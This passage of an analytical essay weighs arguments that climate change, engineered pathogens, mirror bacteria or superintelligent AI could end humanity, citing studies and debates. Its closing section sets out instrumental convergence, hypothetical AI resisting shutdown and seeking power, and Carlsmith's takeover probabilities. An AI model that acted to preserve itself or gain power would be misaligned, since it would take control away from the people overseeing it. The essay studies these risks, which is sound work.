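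How seriously to take this tail depends on how likely a high climate sensitivity is. In "Climate Endgame", Kemp and colleagues put the probability that it exceeds 4.5°C at 18%, which looks too high. Hausfather's version of FaIR, which its developers tuned to the IPCC's assessment, has a median sensitivity of 3°C and a 5–95% range of 2.0 to 5.1°C. A smooth curve fitted to those figures gives about a 10% chance of exceeding 4.5°C. The next IPCC report may revise sensitivity upwards. Pielke expects political pressure on scientists to find new reasons to project large changes now that projected emissions have come down, though he accepts that such revisions could be scientifically legitimate.

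The case for extinction is stronger after 2100, because warming continues. Under High, the chance of passing 4°C is about 60% by 2150 and 95% by 2300, and roughly a fifth of the simulations reach 5°C by 2150. Under Medium, the chance of passing 4°C rises to one in four by 2150. In May, working from the placeholders, Hausfather and colleagues wrote that High would roughly match the warming of RCP8.5 by 2150. The final figures fall short of that, since they imply a middle estimate only slightly above 4°C, but some of the warming in the old worst case is now projected for the next century instead of this one.

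### Tipping points and the loss of clouds

The formula assumes that the climate responds smoothly, but it may not. A tipping point is a threshold past which part of the Earth system keeps changing even if people stop emitting greenhouse gases. For example, thawing Arctic soil releases carbon dioxide and methane, which cause more thawing. Drought and fire in the Amazon can also release stored carbon, which adds to warming. Kemp and colleagues worry most about a "tipping cascade", in which passing one threshold makes it easier to pass another.

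Ripple, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *The risk of a hothouse Earth trajectory*, argue that feedbacks of this kind could commit the planet to a much hotter state with long-lasting and possibly irreversible consequences. They conclude that precaution is essential because nobody knows exactly where the thresholds are. This is a good reason to cut emissions but weak evidence for extinction, because uncertainty about a threshold does not make it likely that people will cross it, and an irreversible change can be slow or survivable. For example, simulations that Kemp and colleagues cite suggest that West Antarctica's ice would begin an irreversible retreat at about 2°C of warming, and that 6 to 9°C could eventually melt enough of East Antarctica's ice to raise the sea by more than 40 metres. That rise would flood most of the world's major ports, but slowly enough for people to move away.

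Cloud loss could add warming much faster. Kemp and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Schneider, Kaul and Pressel, who simulated the low, flat stratocumulus clouds that shade large parts of the subtropical oceans. These clouds persist because their tops radiate heat upwards, and the cooled air sinks and stirs up fresh moisture from the sea. Extra carbon dioxide and water vapour block this cooling. In the simulation, the clouds broke up when carbon dioxide reached about 1,200 ppm, and the loss of shade warmed the world by about another 8°C. The clouds re-formed only after carbon dioxide had fallen well below that level.

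With a sensitivity of 3°C, 1,200 ppm already means an eventual 6.3°C of warming, so the total would exceed 14°C. No other published mechanism comes as close to a direct climatic route to extinction. But the study modelled a small patch of ocean in detail and represented the rest of the atmosphere very crudely, and the threshold rises if the sinking air above the clouds weakens as the planet warms. Global climate models cannot check the result properly because their grids are too coarse to represent these clouds. Kemp and colleagues wrote in 2022 that carbon dioxide might approach the threshold by 2100. That was reasonable because it nearly reaches 1,200 ppm by then under SSP5-8.5, though not under High. If emissions stayed at High's 2100 level of 55 billion tonnes a year and 60% remained in the air, reaching 1,200 ppm would take more than another century.

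### How warming could kill on a large scale

Kemp and colleagues expect the main killers to be famine and undernutrition, extreme weather, conflict, and diseases that insects and other animals carry.

Heat can kill directly by stopping the body from cooling itself. People shed heat mainly by sweating, which works only if the sweat evaporates, so physiologists use the wet-bulb temperature, the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth. In 2010 Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber argued that nobody can survive a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C for more than several hours, even resting in the shade with plenty of water. They estimated that some regions would start to pass this limit at about 7°C of global warming, and that most of the places where people now live would pass it at 11 or 12°C. In later laboratory tests, healthy young adults started to lose control of their body temperature at a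 wet-bulb temperature nearer 31°C in humid air, so dangerous conditions will arrive sooner than the 2010 paper implied.

Air conditioning protects people from heat above the limit only while the power stays on. Kemp and colleagues therefore want researchers to study hazards in combination, such as a cyclone that wrecks the electricity grid just before a heatwave.

Estimates of how many people will be exposed to dangerous heat are not estimates of how many will die. Kemp and colleagues cite the IPCC's claim that half to three-quarters of humanity could face life-threatening heat and humidity by 2100. Camilo Mora and colleagues estimated in 2017 that about 30% of people already live with potentially deadly conditions on at least 20 days a year, and most of those people survive. Kemp and colleagues also project that by 2070 around 2 billion people will live in places with an average annual temperature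 above 29°C, compared with 30 million today. People can live in such places, at least in small populations that can bring in food from elsewhere. It is much less clear whether 2 billion could, since many of them would be farmers who work outdoors in unstable countries.

Food shortages are a more convincing route to deaths on a vast scale, because one bad season can affect several continents. The top four maize exporters supply most of the maize traded internationally. According to research that Kemp and colleagues cite, the chance that all four lose more than a tenth of their production in the same year is 7% at 2°C of warming and 86% at 4°C. The calculation assumes that plant breeders make no progress on heat tolerance, which is pessimistic over many decades. A 10% loss would be terrible for people who already spend most of their income on food, but it would still leave most of the crop.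 Much of the world's maize feeds animals, so rich countries could also release grain by eating less meat.

A failed harvest can set off a cascade of other harms. Governments can ban food exports to protect their own citizens, which passes the shortage on to countries that depend on imports. Although the world harvest was good in 2008, the price of rice roughly tripled within months, largely because exporters restricted sales and importers panicked. Kemp and colleagues imagine longer cascades, in which hunger and lost land bring down weak governments, neighbouring states fight, and the fighting disrupts trade further. They mapped the places that will become extremely hot by about 2070 against an index of state fragility and found a striking overlap. They also marked the capitals of nuclear-armed states and the laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens.

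A map can show where trouble might occur, but not how much worse warming would make it. Kemp and colleagues call the relationship between climate and conflict "complicated" and describe climate as a possible risk factor, especially where ethnic conflict already exists. Their fragility index describes governments as they are now, and many will be stronger or weaker by 2070. The paper's case for mass death is mostly a list of mechanisms that could each do great harm and might reinforce one another. There is good evidence for some of the mechanisms, but the strength of the links between them is largely unknown.

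### The exchange over "Climate Endgame"

Kemp and colleagues agree that the evidence is thin, which is the main point of "Climate Endgame". They defined extreme climate change as 3°C or more by 2100, and a global catastrophe as the loss of a quarter of the world's population along with severe disruption of systems such as food supply. They asked why so few people study either. In one review of 2,143 papers on health and climate change, only 189 had a dedicated discussion of the more extreme effects or of systemic risks such as famine and conflict. They blamed the Paris Agreement's focus on 1.5 and 2°C, the difficulty of the research, and a professional habit of "erring on the side of least drama". They proposed a research programme and a special IPCC report on catastrophic climate change.

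Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke and Justin Ritchie replied in the same journal that researchers should neither understate nor overstate catastrophic risks. They did not object to studying bad outcomes, but they thought climate research already focused far too heavily on implausible scenarios, especially RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5, so a call for still more attention to extremes misdescribed the problem. Kemp and colleagues answered in a letter that catastrophic climate risks were "neglected, plausible, and safe to study". They argued that moderate emissions could also cause extreme warming if the climate is highly sensitive or feedbacks are strong.

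The two sides were largely counting different things. Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie counted studies that used a very high emissions scenario. Kemp and colleagues relied on text searches of IPCC reports, which had found that warming of 3°C or more received less coverage than its likelihood deserved. Both findings can be true, because a researcher may use a very high emissions scenario such as RCP8.5 only because strong warming makes a change in rainfall easier to detect, without studying how that change would affect a government or a food market.

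The critics have turned out to be right about emissions. In 2022 Kemp and colleagues still argued that RCP8.5 deserved attention because it best matched cumulative emissions to date, and they described the SSP3-7.0 scenario as "middle-of-the-road". Emissions from 2024 to 2100 are a third higher in SSP3-7.0 than in the new High scenario. The projection of 2 billion people in extreme heat by 2070 also uses SSP3-7.0, along with rapid population growth, so it now exceeds the worst case, or would at least be reached later than 2070. Pielke goes further and wants scientists to reconsider tens of thousands of studies that depend on the discarded scenarios.

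The reply by Kemp and colleagues is convincing about how the climate could respond to emissions. Schmidt makes much the same argument, that lower emissions can have similar effects if the climate is more sensitive or natural carbon stores release more than expected. The reply is less convincing about the hottest outcomes. A sensitive climate can bring 4.4°C of warming by 2100 under the High scenario, but only something like the loss of the clouds would push warming far beyond that. "Climate Endgame" strictly needs to show only that the danger should be studied, and the lack of research is a reason to study it, though it doesn't make the danger any larger.

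### From mass death to extinction

Of the four steps, the one from billions of deaths to extinction has the least evidence. In "Climate Endgame", Kemp and colleagues count the loss of a quarter of humanity as a global catastrophe, which would leave about 6 billion people alive. They report that the closest attempts to examine how climate change could lead to extinction or global catastrophe have come from popular science books. One of these, Mark Lynas's *Our Final Warning*, concludes that 6°C of warming "imperils even the survival of humans as a species". Warming of 6°C would be disastrous, but it would leave large areas cool enough to live in. Some of these, in Canada and Siberia, would be warmer and easier to farm than they are today, though thin soils would limit the crops.

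The geological record gives some support to the view that climate change could end humanity. Climate change played a part in all five of the great mass extinctions, and by 2100 people may have added enough carbon to pass thresholds that preceded earlier extinctions. Those events killed most species, partly by depleting the oceans of oxygen. But they took thousands of years or longer, and the species that died out could not store grain, build shelters or move crops to a new latitude, as people can. In the early Eocene, some 50 million years ago, the world was also more than 10°C warmer than in preindustrial times, yet mammals, including early primates, did well even at high latitudes. Today's warming is much faster, which is hard on ecosystems, but its speed alone seems unlikely to make every part of the planet uninhabitable.

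Toby Ord and William MacAskill, philosophers who take existential risk very seriously, consider direct extinction from climate change very unlikely. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord looked for a mechanism that could kill everyone and did not find a convincing one. He argued that even with 20°C of warming, many coastal areas and some highlands would never become lethally hot and humid. MacAskill wrote in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that 15°C of warming would not take most regions past the lethal limits for crops. Ord's claim is safer, because a crop can fail long before the heat kills it, and 15°C is so far outside farmers' experience that nobody should be confident about harvests. Still, to argue that warming would cause extinction, one would have to show that food production would fail everywhere, including in the coolest places, and that the few thousand people needed to continue the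 species could not live by fishing, herding or gathering.

Both philosophers worry more about indirect risks. Ord treats climate change as a stress that makes other disasters more likely, such as war between great powers. MacAskill, like Bostrom, worries that survivors of a collapse might not have the coal they would need. Kemp and colleagues add that warming is a latent risk, which would matter most after another catastrophe such as a nuclear war. If farmers had to start again in a world 4°C warmer, the old grain belts would no longer suit the old crops, and much of the carbon dioxide would stay in the air for thousands of years.

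This version of the argument doesn't require lethal heat at the poles or the disappearance of clouds, so the retirement of SSP5-8.5 weakens it less. But its strength depends on how dangerous the other threats are and how much warming worsens them. Kemp and colleagues suggest that researchers use complex models built to study past crises, such as the financial crash of 2007–2008, to simulate standard catastrophes and see which regions would run short of food or other essentials.

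## The case that synthetic biology could end humanity

Some places will probably stay cool enough to live in however hot the planet gets, but a disease could follow people there. There are two separate arguments that synthetic biology could produce something that kills everyone. The first is about engineered pathogens, which would spread from person to person as ordinary ones do but kill more of the people they infected. The second is about mirror bacteria, which nobody has made and which might live in soil, water and the bodies of many species. Centuries of epidemics provide evidence about the first argument, but mirror bacteria have no precedent, so the second has to rely on chemistry, immunology and ecology.

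### Engineered pathogens and the record of epidemics

The argument about engineered pathogens has three premises: people can make a pathogen worse than any natural one, somebody will make and release one, and it will reach nearly everyone.

The worst natural epidemics fell far short of extinction. The influenza of 1918 killed between 1 and 5% of the world's population. The diseases that Europeans brought to the Americas are the closest historical test of what happens when one new disease after another strikes people who have no immunity. Alexander Koch and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the indigenous population had fallen by about 90% by 1600, mostly through epidemics, though war, enslavement and hunger added to the deaths.

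Disease seldom wipes out other species either. It contributed to fewer than 4% of recorded species extinctions since 1500. In 1950, Australian scientists released a virus to control the country's rabbits. At first it killed more than 99% of those it infected, but the rabbit population survived. Within a few years milder strains had largely replaced the original, because rabbits infected with them lived longer and passed the virus to more rabbits. The rabbits also evolved some resistance.

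Even so, people could plausibly engineer a germ worse than any found in nature. Natural selection favours germs that spread, and killing the host usually doesn't help a germ spread, so there is no reason to think that the deadliest natural disease is the deadliest possible one. But an engineered germ would also spread less well if its victims died too quickly, and it would keep evolving after its release, as the rabbit virus did. Nobody knows how much worse than nature an engineered germ could be, and nobody could find out by experiment without creating the danger.

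A government, a private group or a laboratory accident could release such an agent. Several governments ran large biological weapons programmes in the twentieth century. The Biological Weapons Convention now forbids them, though some may continue in secret. But a government has little use for a weapon that would also kill its own citizens. Groups that might want to kill everyone are rare. The best-known example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with apocalyptic beliefs, which had money and trained scientists, but its attempts to use anthrax in the 1990s killed nobody. The cult then turned to nerve gas, which killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. A laboratory accident could happen without any intent to kill, but somebody would still need a reason to have made so dangerous an agent.

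### How much skill it takes

Small groups have mostly lacked the skill. AI chatbots now outperform specialists on many written tests of biology, so many researchers worry that a chatbot could replace years of training. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together represented the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. None of the tasks involved a dangerous germ.

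Hong and colleagues gave the participants goals but no instructions. They randomly assigned 77 people to a group that could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that companies add to catch dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced them.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three central tasks, so AI made no measurable difference to the main result. It did seem to help people get further, since the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. On one task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical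 task by about 1.4. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that AI reduced the chance of success. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because laboratory work is easier to learn by watching somebody do it.

The main result is weaker evidence than it looks because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It gives fair evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models but cannot exclude a moderate one.

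The trial is even weaker evidence about later models. Hong and colleagues note that newer AI systems built for biology make far fewer errors, and that people are likely to get better at using such tools. They warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. But in other ways the trial was easier than real life, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and never had to combine the tasks into one project.

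Even a large effect in the trial with beginners would have shown only that AI helps them repeat what trained biologists already do. Such help would make a catastrophe more likely but would hardly change the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. Designing an agent worse than any in nature would take original research. An AI that could do such research as well as the best biologists could help directly with that, but a trial with beginners cannot measure whether an AI has this ability.

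### Reaching nearly everyone

The remaining premise, that the disease reaches nearly everyone, is the weakest. Suppose that at the start of an epidemic, each infected person infects three others. In the standard textbook model, in which people mix at random and never change their behaviour, about 94% of the population eventually catches the disease. The epidemic dies out because too few people can still catch it to keep it going. Nearly 500 million of today's eight billion people would escape infection. A more contagious disease would miss fewer people, but in reality people do not mix at random, and they avoid each other when they are frightened.

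A pandemic could also kill people it never infected. In 2023, Anjali Gopal and colleagues described a fast-moving pandemic that disrupts food, water, power and policing. They said this could cause civilization to collapse, which is a weaker claim than saying it could cause extinction.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie think the probability of extinction from bioweapons may be "extremely low", but they argue that reducing it is worth the money because extinction would prevent all future lives as well as ending present ones. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average if only people alive today count, and vastly more if future generations count too. Counting future generations, they estimate that reducing the risk would cost between ten cents and tens of dollars per year of life saved. That estimate depends on valuing people who do not yet exist, which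 not everyone accepts. Because they are arguing for insurance against an unlikely disaster, their argument is not evidence that the disaster is likely.

### Mirror bacteria and the handedness of life

Many molecules come in two forms that, like left and right gloves, are mirror images and cannot be turned to match each other. Chemists call this property chirality, or handedness. Living things use almost entirely one form of each molecule. Nineteen of the twenty standard amino acids, the units that make up proteins, have a handedness, and cells build their proteins from the left-handed versions. DNA is right-handed. Handedness matters because biological molecules work by fitting together, and a molecule of the wrong handedness fits badly.

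A mirror bacterium would have all these molecules reversed. Its parts would still fit together, so with suitable food it would grow like the ordinary bacterium it was modelled on. Such a cell would have to be made in a laboratory, because existing life evolves in small steps and could not reverse every molecule at once.

In February 2019, some 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to think of ambitious projects for the US National Science Foundation, and chose mirror bacteria as a strong candidate. John Glass, who attended, told Ornes (2026), in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, that everybody liked the idea and that no immunologist was there. Chemists had pointed out in 1992 that mirror organisms would be immune to attack by normal life, but this had seemed too remote to worry about. In 2022 Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute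 of Technology, described the danger to the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, hoping Relman would find a mistake in the reasoning. Relman asked ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists about it, and none of them could dismiss it.

In December 2024, 38 scientists signed a public warning about mirror bacteria, which some of them had long hoped to create. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) argued that such bacteria would probably evade many of the immune defences of humans, animals and plants. The scientists published a 299-page technical report alongside the article.

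An immune system has to detect an invader before it can respond. Macrophages, the cells that find and swallow bacteria, detect them with receptors that also have a handedness, so they might fail to recognise a mirror cell. Other parts of the immune system cut an invader's proteins into pieces and display them, which helps the body make the right antibodies. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted this cutting and did not reliably trigger antibody production. Timothy Hand, an immunologist who signed the warning, told Ornes that mirror bacteria had not seemed worrying at first, because mammals can make antibodies against any shape. Hand became concerned after working through the steps that come before antibody production.

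Bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin, mouth, gut and lungs, and a healthy immune system kills them. If it failed to kill mirror bacteria, they could multiply in the body without being specially adapted to humans. The American Society for Microbiology's *Mirror Bacteria* (2025) compares this to immune deficiencies, which can make even normally harmless bacteria dangerous. Since the weakness would lie in features that humans share with other animals, and to some extent with plants, one mirror bacterium might infect a very wide range of species.

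Outside the body, mirror bacteria would face fewer threats than ordinary ones. Phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, could not reproduce in them. Many of the single-celled organisms that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them, and most natural antibiotics might not work on them. Mirror bacteria would have more trouble finding food, because most sugars and amino acids in nature have the wrong handedness for them. But some nutrients have no handedness, and Adamala and colleagues think that many environments, including the insides of animals, contain enough of these for mirror versions of common bacteria to grow.

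They "cannot rule out" a mirror bacterium that invades many ecosystems and causes lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, by McCarty and Moorhouse, quotes the technical report's warning that mirror bacteria could "directly drive vulnerable plant and animal species to extinction". According to Hanks in The Debrief, the report also mentions the loss of keystone species, on which whole ecosystems depend.

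The article does not say that humanity would die out, but others go further. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) describes the warning as one of an existential risk to humanity, and Esvelt told Ornes that nobody had seriously tried to refute the hypothesis that mirror life could wipe out everything. That would be worrying, but an untested hypothesis has much weaker support than one that has passed a test.

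### Doubts about making mirror bacteria, and about immunity

According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), researchers have made mirror proteins, mirror DNA and parts of a cell's machinery, but no mirror organism that can reproduce. Adamala and colleagues thought in 2024 that the ability to make one was at least a decade away, and Ireland gives a range of 10 to 30 years. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror molecules at Westlake University in China, thinks even these estimates overstate what science can do. *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?* (Zhu, 2025) reports that it took nearly four years to make a mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, the longest single chain so far. A mirror bacterium would need hundreds or thousands of different components, many of which nobody has yet characterised. Biologists do not even know how to assemble an ordinary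 living cell from its separate parts.

Zhu's laboratory would suffer if funders restricted mirror chemistry too broadly, but the description of the difficulties is specific and hard to dispute. It is more useful for predicting progress over the next few years than over the next few decades. AI could speed up the work, though *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that current models predict mirror components poorly because they have so little data to learn from. The difficulty of making a mirror bacterium also does not affect what it would do once made.

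Zhu's other objection does bear on that, and it concerns glycans, complex sugars that bacteria carry and that vary in handedness much more than proteins or DNA do. Some scientists point out that immune systems already meet glycans of both handednesses on ordinary germs and can recognise either. A whole mirror bacterium might therefore provoke a stronger reaction than an isolated mirror protein does. If so, the experiments with mirror proteins make the danger look worse than it is.

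Researchers could test whether immune systems would miss mirror bacteria by exposing immune cells to mirror versions of the molecules on a bacterium's surface, which would not require making a mirror cell. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, told Ireland that such work should be the next big priority and should not be hard to do. Until somebody does it, the claim has good theoretical support but little evidence. Andy Ellington, a synthetic biologist at the University of Texas, told Ornes that mirror life came at about "position 382" on a list of possible harms to the human race. But Ellington also said that the risk was very difficult to assess because so much was unknown, so his ranking seems to have little basis.

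### The dispute over whether mirror bacteria could spread

In May 2026, *Ecological constraints to mirror life*, by Pla-Mauri, Maull and colleagues, challenged the ecological part of the warning. It used mathematical models to examine whether a few mirror bacteria could establish themselves among ordinary ones, and the abstract of the first version concluded that widespread establishment was "highly unlikely". Chemistry World's *Would mirror life really threaten our own?* reported that the models showed natural cells would outcompete mirror cells in the wild. By the end of June, a revised abstract had dropped the sentence containing "highly unlikely" and said only that mirror life "might face severe limitations".

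The models divide food into molecules with natural handedness, mirror handedness, or no handedness. Ordinary organisms constantly make and recycle the natural kind, while the mirror kind is almost absent. So a mirror cell can use food without handedness as well as ordinary competitors can, but it gets little from the other two kinds.

Native bacteria multiply until they have eaten their food down to the level at which new cells only just replace dead ones. A newcomer has to live on what is left. In the simplest model that Pla-Mauri and colleagues give, the growth of a small mirror population is:

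r = k × d(native) − d(mirror)

Here k is the mirror cells' growth rate as a fraction of the native cells' rate on the same food, and each d is a death rate. Native cells deplete the food until they can grow only fast enough to replace their own losses, so their death rate sets how fast the mirror cells can grow. Mirror bacteria spread if r is above zero and die out if it is below zero.

If both kinds of cell die at the same rate, mirror cells cannot outcompete native ones, because k is less than 1. But the death rates may differ greatly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ordinary causes kill both kinds of bacteria at a rate of 0.2 per cell per day, and that predators and phages kill natives at a further 0.6. Suppose also that mirror cells escape predators and phages completely but grow at only 40% of the natives' rate.

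| Rate per cell per day | With predators and phages | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Native deaths, and so native growth | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Mirror growth, at 40% of native growth | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Mirror deaths | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Net change in mirror population | +0.12 | −0.12 |

A small mirror population doubles about every six days when predators and phages are present, but halves in that time without them. The predators cannot eat mirror cells, but they kill native cells, which leaves more food for the mirror cells.

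In their July *Comment on "Ecological constraints to mirror life"*, Agashe, Binder and colleagues (2026) welcomed the models, but their central objection was that many of those in the main text treat death as independent of handedness, which assumes away the mirror cells' chief advantage. When the models include a predator that eats only native bacteria, mirror bacteria can invade. All six scientists, who include Esvelt, Relman and the evolutionary biologist Richard Lenski, had worked on the technical report.

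Pla-Mauri and colleagues knew this but described it as a special case that applies mainly when an ecosystem is already degraded or when predators control native organisms unusually strongly. Agashe and colleagues replied that such strong control is normal. They wrote that most microbes in surface waters, living soils and animals' bodies often die from phages, predators, rival microbes or immune attack, all of which depend on handedness. They also pointed out that the preprint's supplement contains further models in which invasion succeeds, and that these are mentioned in only one sentence of the main text.

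The two groups agree on the mathematics. According to the supplement, a mirror cell can spread despite growing more slowly than natives, as long as escaping predators and phages more than makes up for the slower growth. So Agashe and colleagues are right that the models do not support a general conclusion that mirror life is unlikely to spread. But their own conclusion depends on numbers that nobody has measured. If predators and phages in the example killed mirror cells at a fifth of the rate at which they kill natives, they would add 0.12 to the mirror death rate and cancel the growth. A mirror cell that grew at less than a quarter of the natives' rate would fail to spread even if it escaped predators and phages completely.

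The comment also answers two more general arguments. Pla-Mauri and colleagues had suggested that Earth has no mirror life today because it could not survive here. Agashe and colleagues think it more likely that evolution never had a way to produce it. Pla-Mauri and colleagues had also treated biodiversity as a firewall against invaders. Agashe and colleagues reply that invasive species often establish themselves in the tropics, where biodiversity is highest. The answer about evolution is convincing, but the one about biodiversity is less so, because a firewall that sometimes fails may still stop most invaders, and the models were about how likely an invasion is.

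### From infection to extinction

A mirror bacterium that reached the blood or most internal organs would face less competition for food than it would in soil, because those parts of the body normally contain few bacteria. Whether it killed its host would depend mainly on the nutrients there and on the immune system. The ecological models therefore help mainly to predict how often people would be exposed to mirror bacteria, and much less to predict what would happen to people after exposure.

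The main weakness in the argument about engineered pathogens is that an ordinary epidemic fades when it runs out of people to infect. This would not apply to mirror bacteria if they became widely established in soil and water, because they would not need people to survive. Someone who had hidden from them for years would still be exposed on coming out. Mirror bacteria might also damage the food supply. Nick Talbot, a plant scientist who signed the warning, says in The Sainsbury Laboratory's *TSL Scientists Advise on Plant Risks of "Mirror Bacteria"* that a mirror bacterium would very probably infect some plants, and that the effect would be devastating if these included major crops. Participants at a workshop of the US National Academies (2026) also discussed disruption of food webs and nutrient cycles.

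The closest natural parallel is probably the chytrid fungus, which infects the skin of frogs and other amphibians. It can persist in water and on species that tolerate it, so it does not disappear when its victims become rare. Ben Scheele and colleagues estimated in 2019 that it had contributed to the decline of at least 501 amphibian species, 90 of which were probably extinct. This shows that a germ with a wide range of hosts can destroy whole species, but most of the species the fungus harmed survived, without medicine or any understanding of what was killing them.

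People would have mirror antibiotics and resistant crops, though perhaps not enough of either. Adamala and colleagues argue that these could prevent only a fraction of the harm, because nobody could deploy them across the whole living world. This is a strong reason never to make mirror bacteria but a weaker reason to expect extinction, since a few thousand people with working antibiotics, protected crops and filtered air might be enough to continue the species. They would have to maintain those defences for as long as the bacteria remained outside, possibly forever.

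## The case that superintelligent AI could end humanity

The argument that superintelligent AI might end humanity rests on four claims: people will build AI far more capable than humans, it may pursue aims its makers did not intend, it could gain power that people cannot take back, and nobody would survive. Unlike mirror bacteria, such an AI could work out where people were hiding. Sceptics dispute different parts of the argument, and the evidence is much stronger for some parts than for others.

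### Why very different goals can favour the same behaviour

The argument relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that many different goals give an agent reason to take the same intermediate steps. It does not assume that an AI would hate people or crave power. Suppose one AI system aims to prove theorems, another to make a shop profitable and a third to cure malaria. All of them could do more with extra money and computing power, and none could finish if somebody switched it off. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) describes the general idea that an agent pursuing almost any goal strongly enough has reason to gather resources, protect itself and stop people from getting in its way.

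Suppose an agent can either accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If its goal is equally likely to favour any of the ten outcomes, there is a 90% chance that its preferred outcome requires staying on. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind in 2021, but for ideal agents with randomly chosen goals. Developers do not choose goals at random, and they can try to train a system to accept shutdown, or to finish a task and stop. So instrumental convergence is a good reason to expect power-seeking from a capable system with an open-ended goal, but it does not show that real systems will have such goals.

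Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, thinks the worry confuses intelligence with ambition. In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that humans want to dominate each other because they evolved in social groups where dominance helped them survive and reproduce, and that an AI, without that history, would lack the drive. The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that a robot sent to fetch coffee cannot fetch it once somebody has switched it off, so it has a reason to stay on even without a survival instinct.

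Russell's reply answers the point about evolution. But LeCun also pointed out that the robot has no reason to stay on once the coffee arrives, and that only a very foolish engineer would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. This objection is stronger, but it depends on engineers being able to reliably give an AI the objectives and safeguards they choose.

### Carlsmith's calculation

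The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote the best-known step-by-step version of the argument, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), while working at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk. Carlsmith considers AI that makes and carries out plans, understands what gaining power would allow it to do, and outperforms the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. He gave each step in the argument a probability, assuming all the earlier steps had happened.

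| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such AI at a reasonable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Versions that would not seek power are much harder to build than versions that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
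| The problem grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The full multiplication is:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051

The low figure for the difficulty of building safe versions reflects reasons on both sides. Safe versions could be hard to build because developers select systems that perform well on some measure without directly controlling or understanding what those systems aim at. But testing should expose many problems, and companies have strong reasons not to release something that might ruin them. Carlsmith also stresses that $1 trillion of damage, about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, is far less severe than the end of human control.

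In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10%. If we now assume that people can build such AI and will want to, and leave the other inputs unchanged, the total is 9.9%. The result is very sensitive to the inputs, ranging from about 1% to about 40% when Carlsmith tried low and high values for every step.

Splitting an argument into steps can also bias the answer. People hesitate to give any step a probability close to 100%, so adding steps tends to push the total down. But an argument with few steps can hide how many things have to go wrong. Carlsmith's three-step version also comes to about 5%, but this is a weak check because Carlsmith chose its probabilities to agree with the original ones. The calculation is more useful for finding where two people disagree than for settling the size of the risk.

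Carlsmith's argument also ends with humanity losing power, which need not mean extinction. Carlsmith notes that an AI could gain power largely by peaceful means, such as selling useful services. To estimate extinction risk, we would have to multiply Carlsmith's original 5.1% by the chance that everyone dies after losing power. If that chance were 50%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the extinction risk would be about 2.6%.

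### How far AI has come

Carlsmith's 35% chance that nobody could build such AI by 2070 looks too high today, because AI can now do some mathematics that no human had managed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unproved since 1859. He found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). It is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and the Lean community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Proofs are an unusually good subject for AI, though, because a computer can immediately check whether a step is valid, which nobody can do for a political strategy or a business plan.

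AI does worse at research whose results are harder to judge. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two leading models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a better way of training language models. They gave each model 3,000 hours on specialised chips and compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. Fable 5 produced no useful improvement. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but its method made training much slower, and adjusting for this reduced the figure to 15%. Newer models whose training data probably included the human method scored higher but still did not match it.

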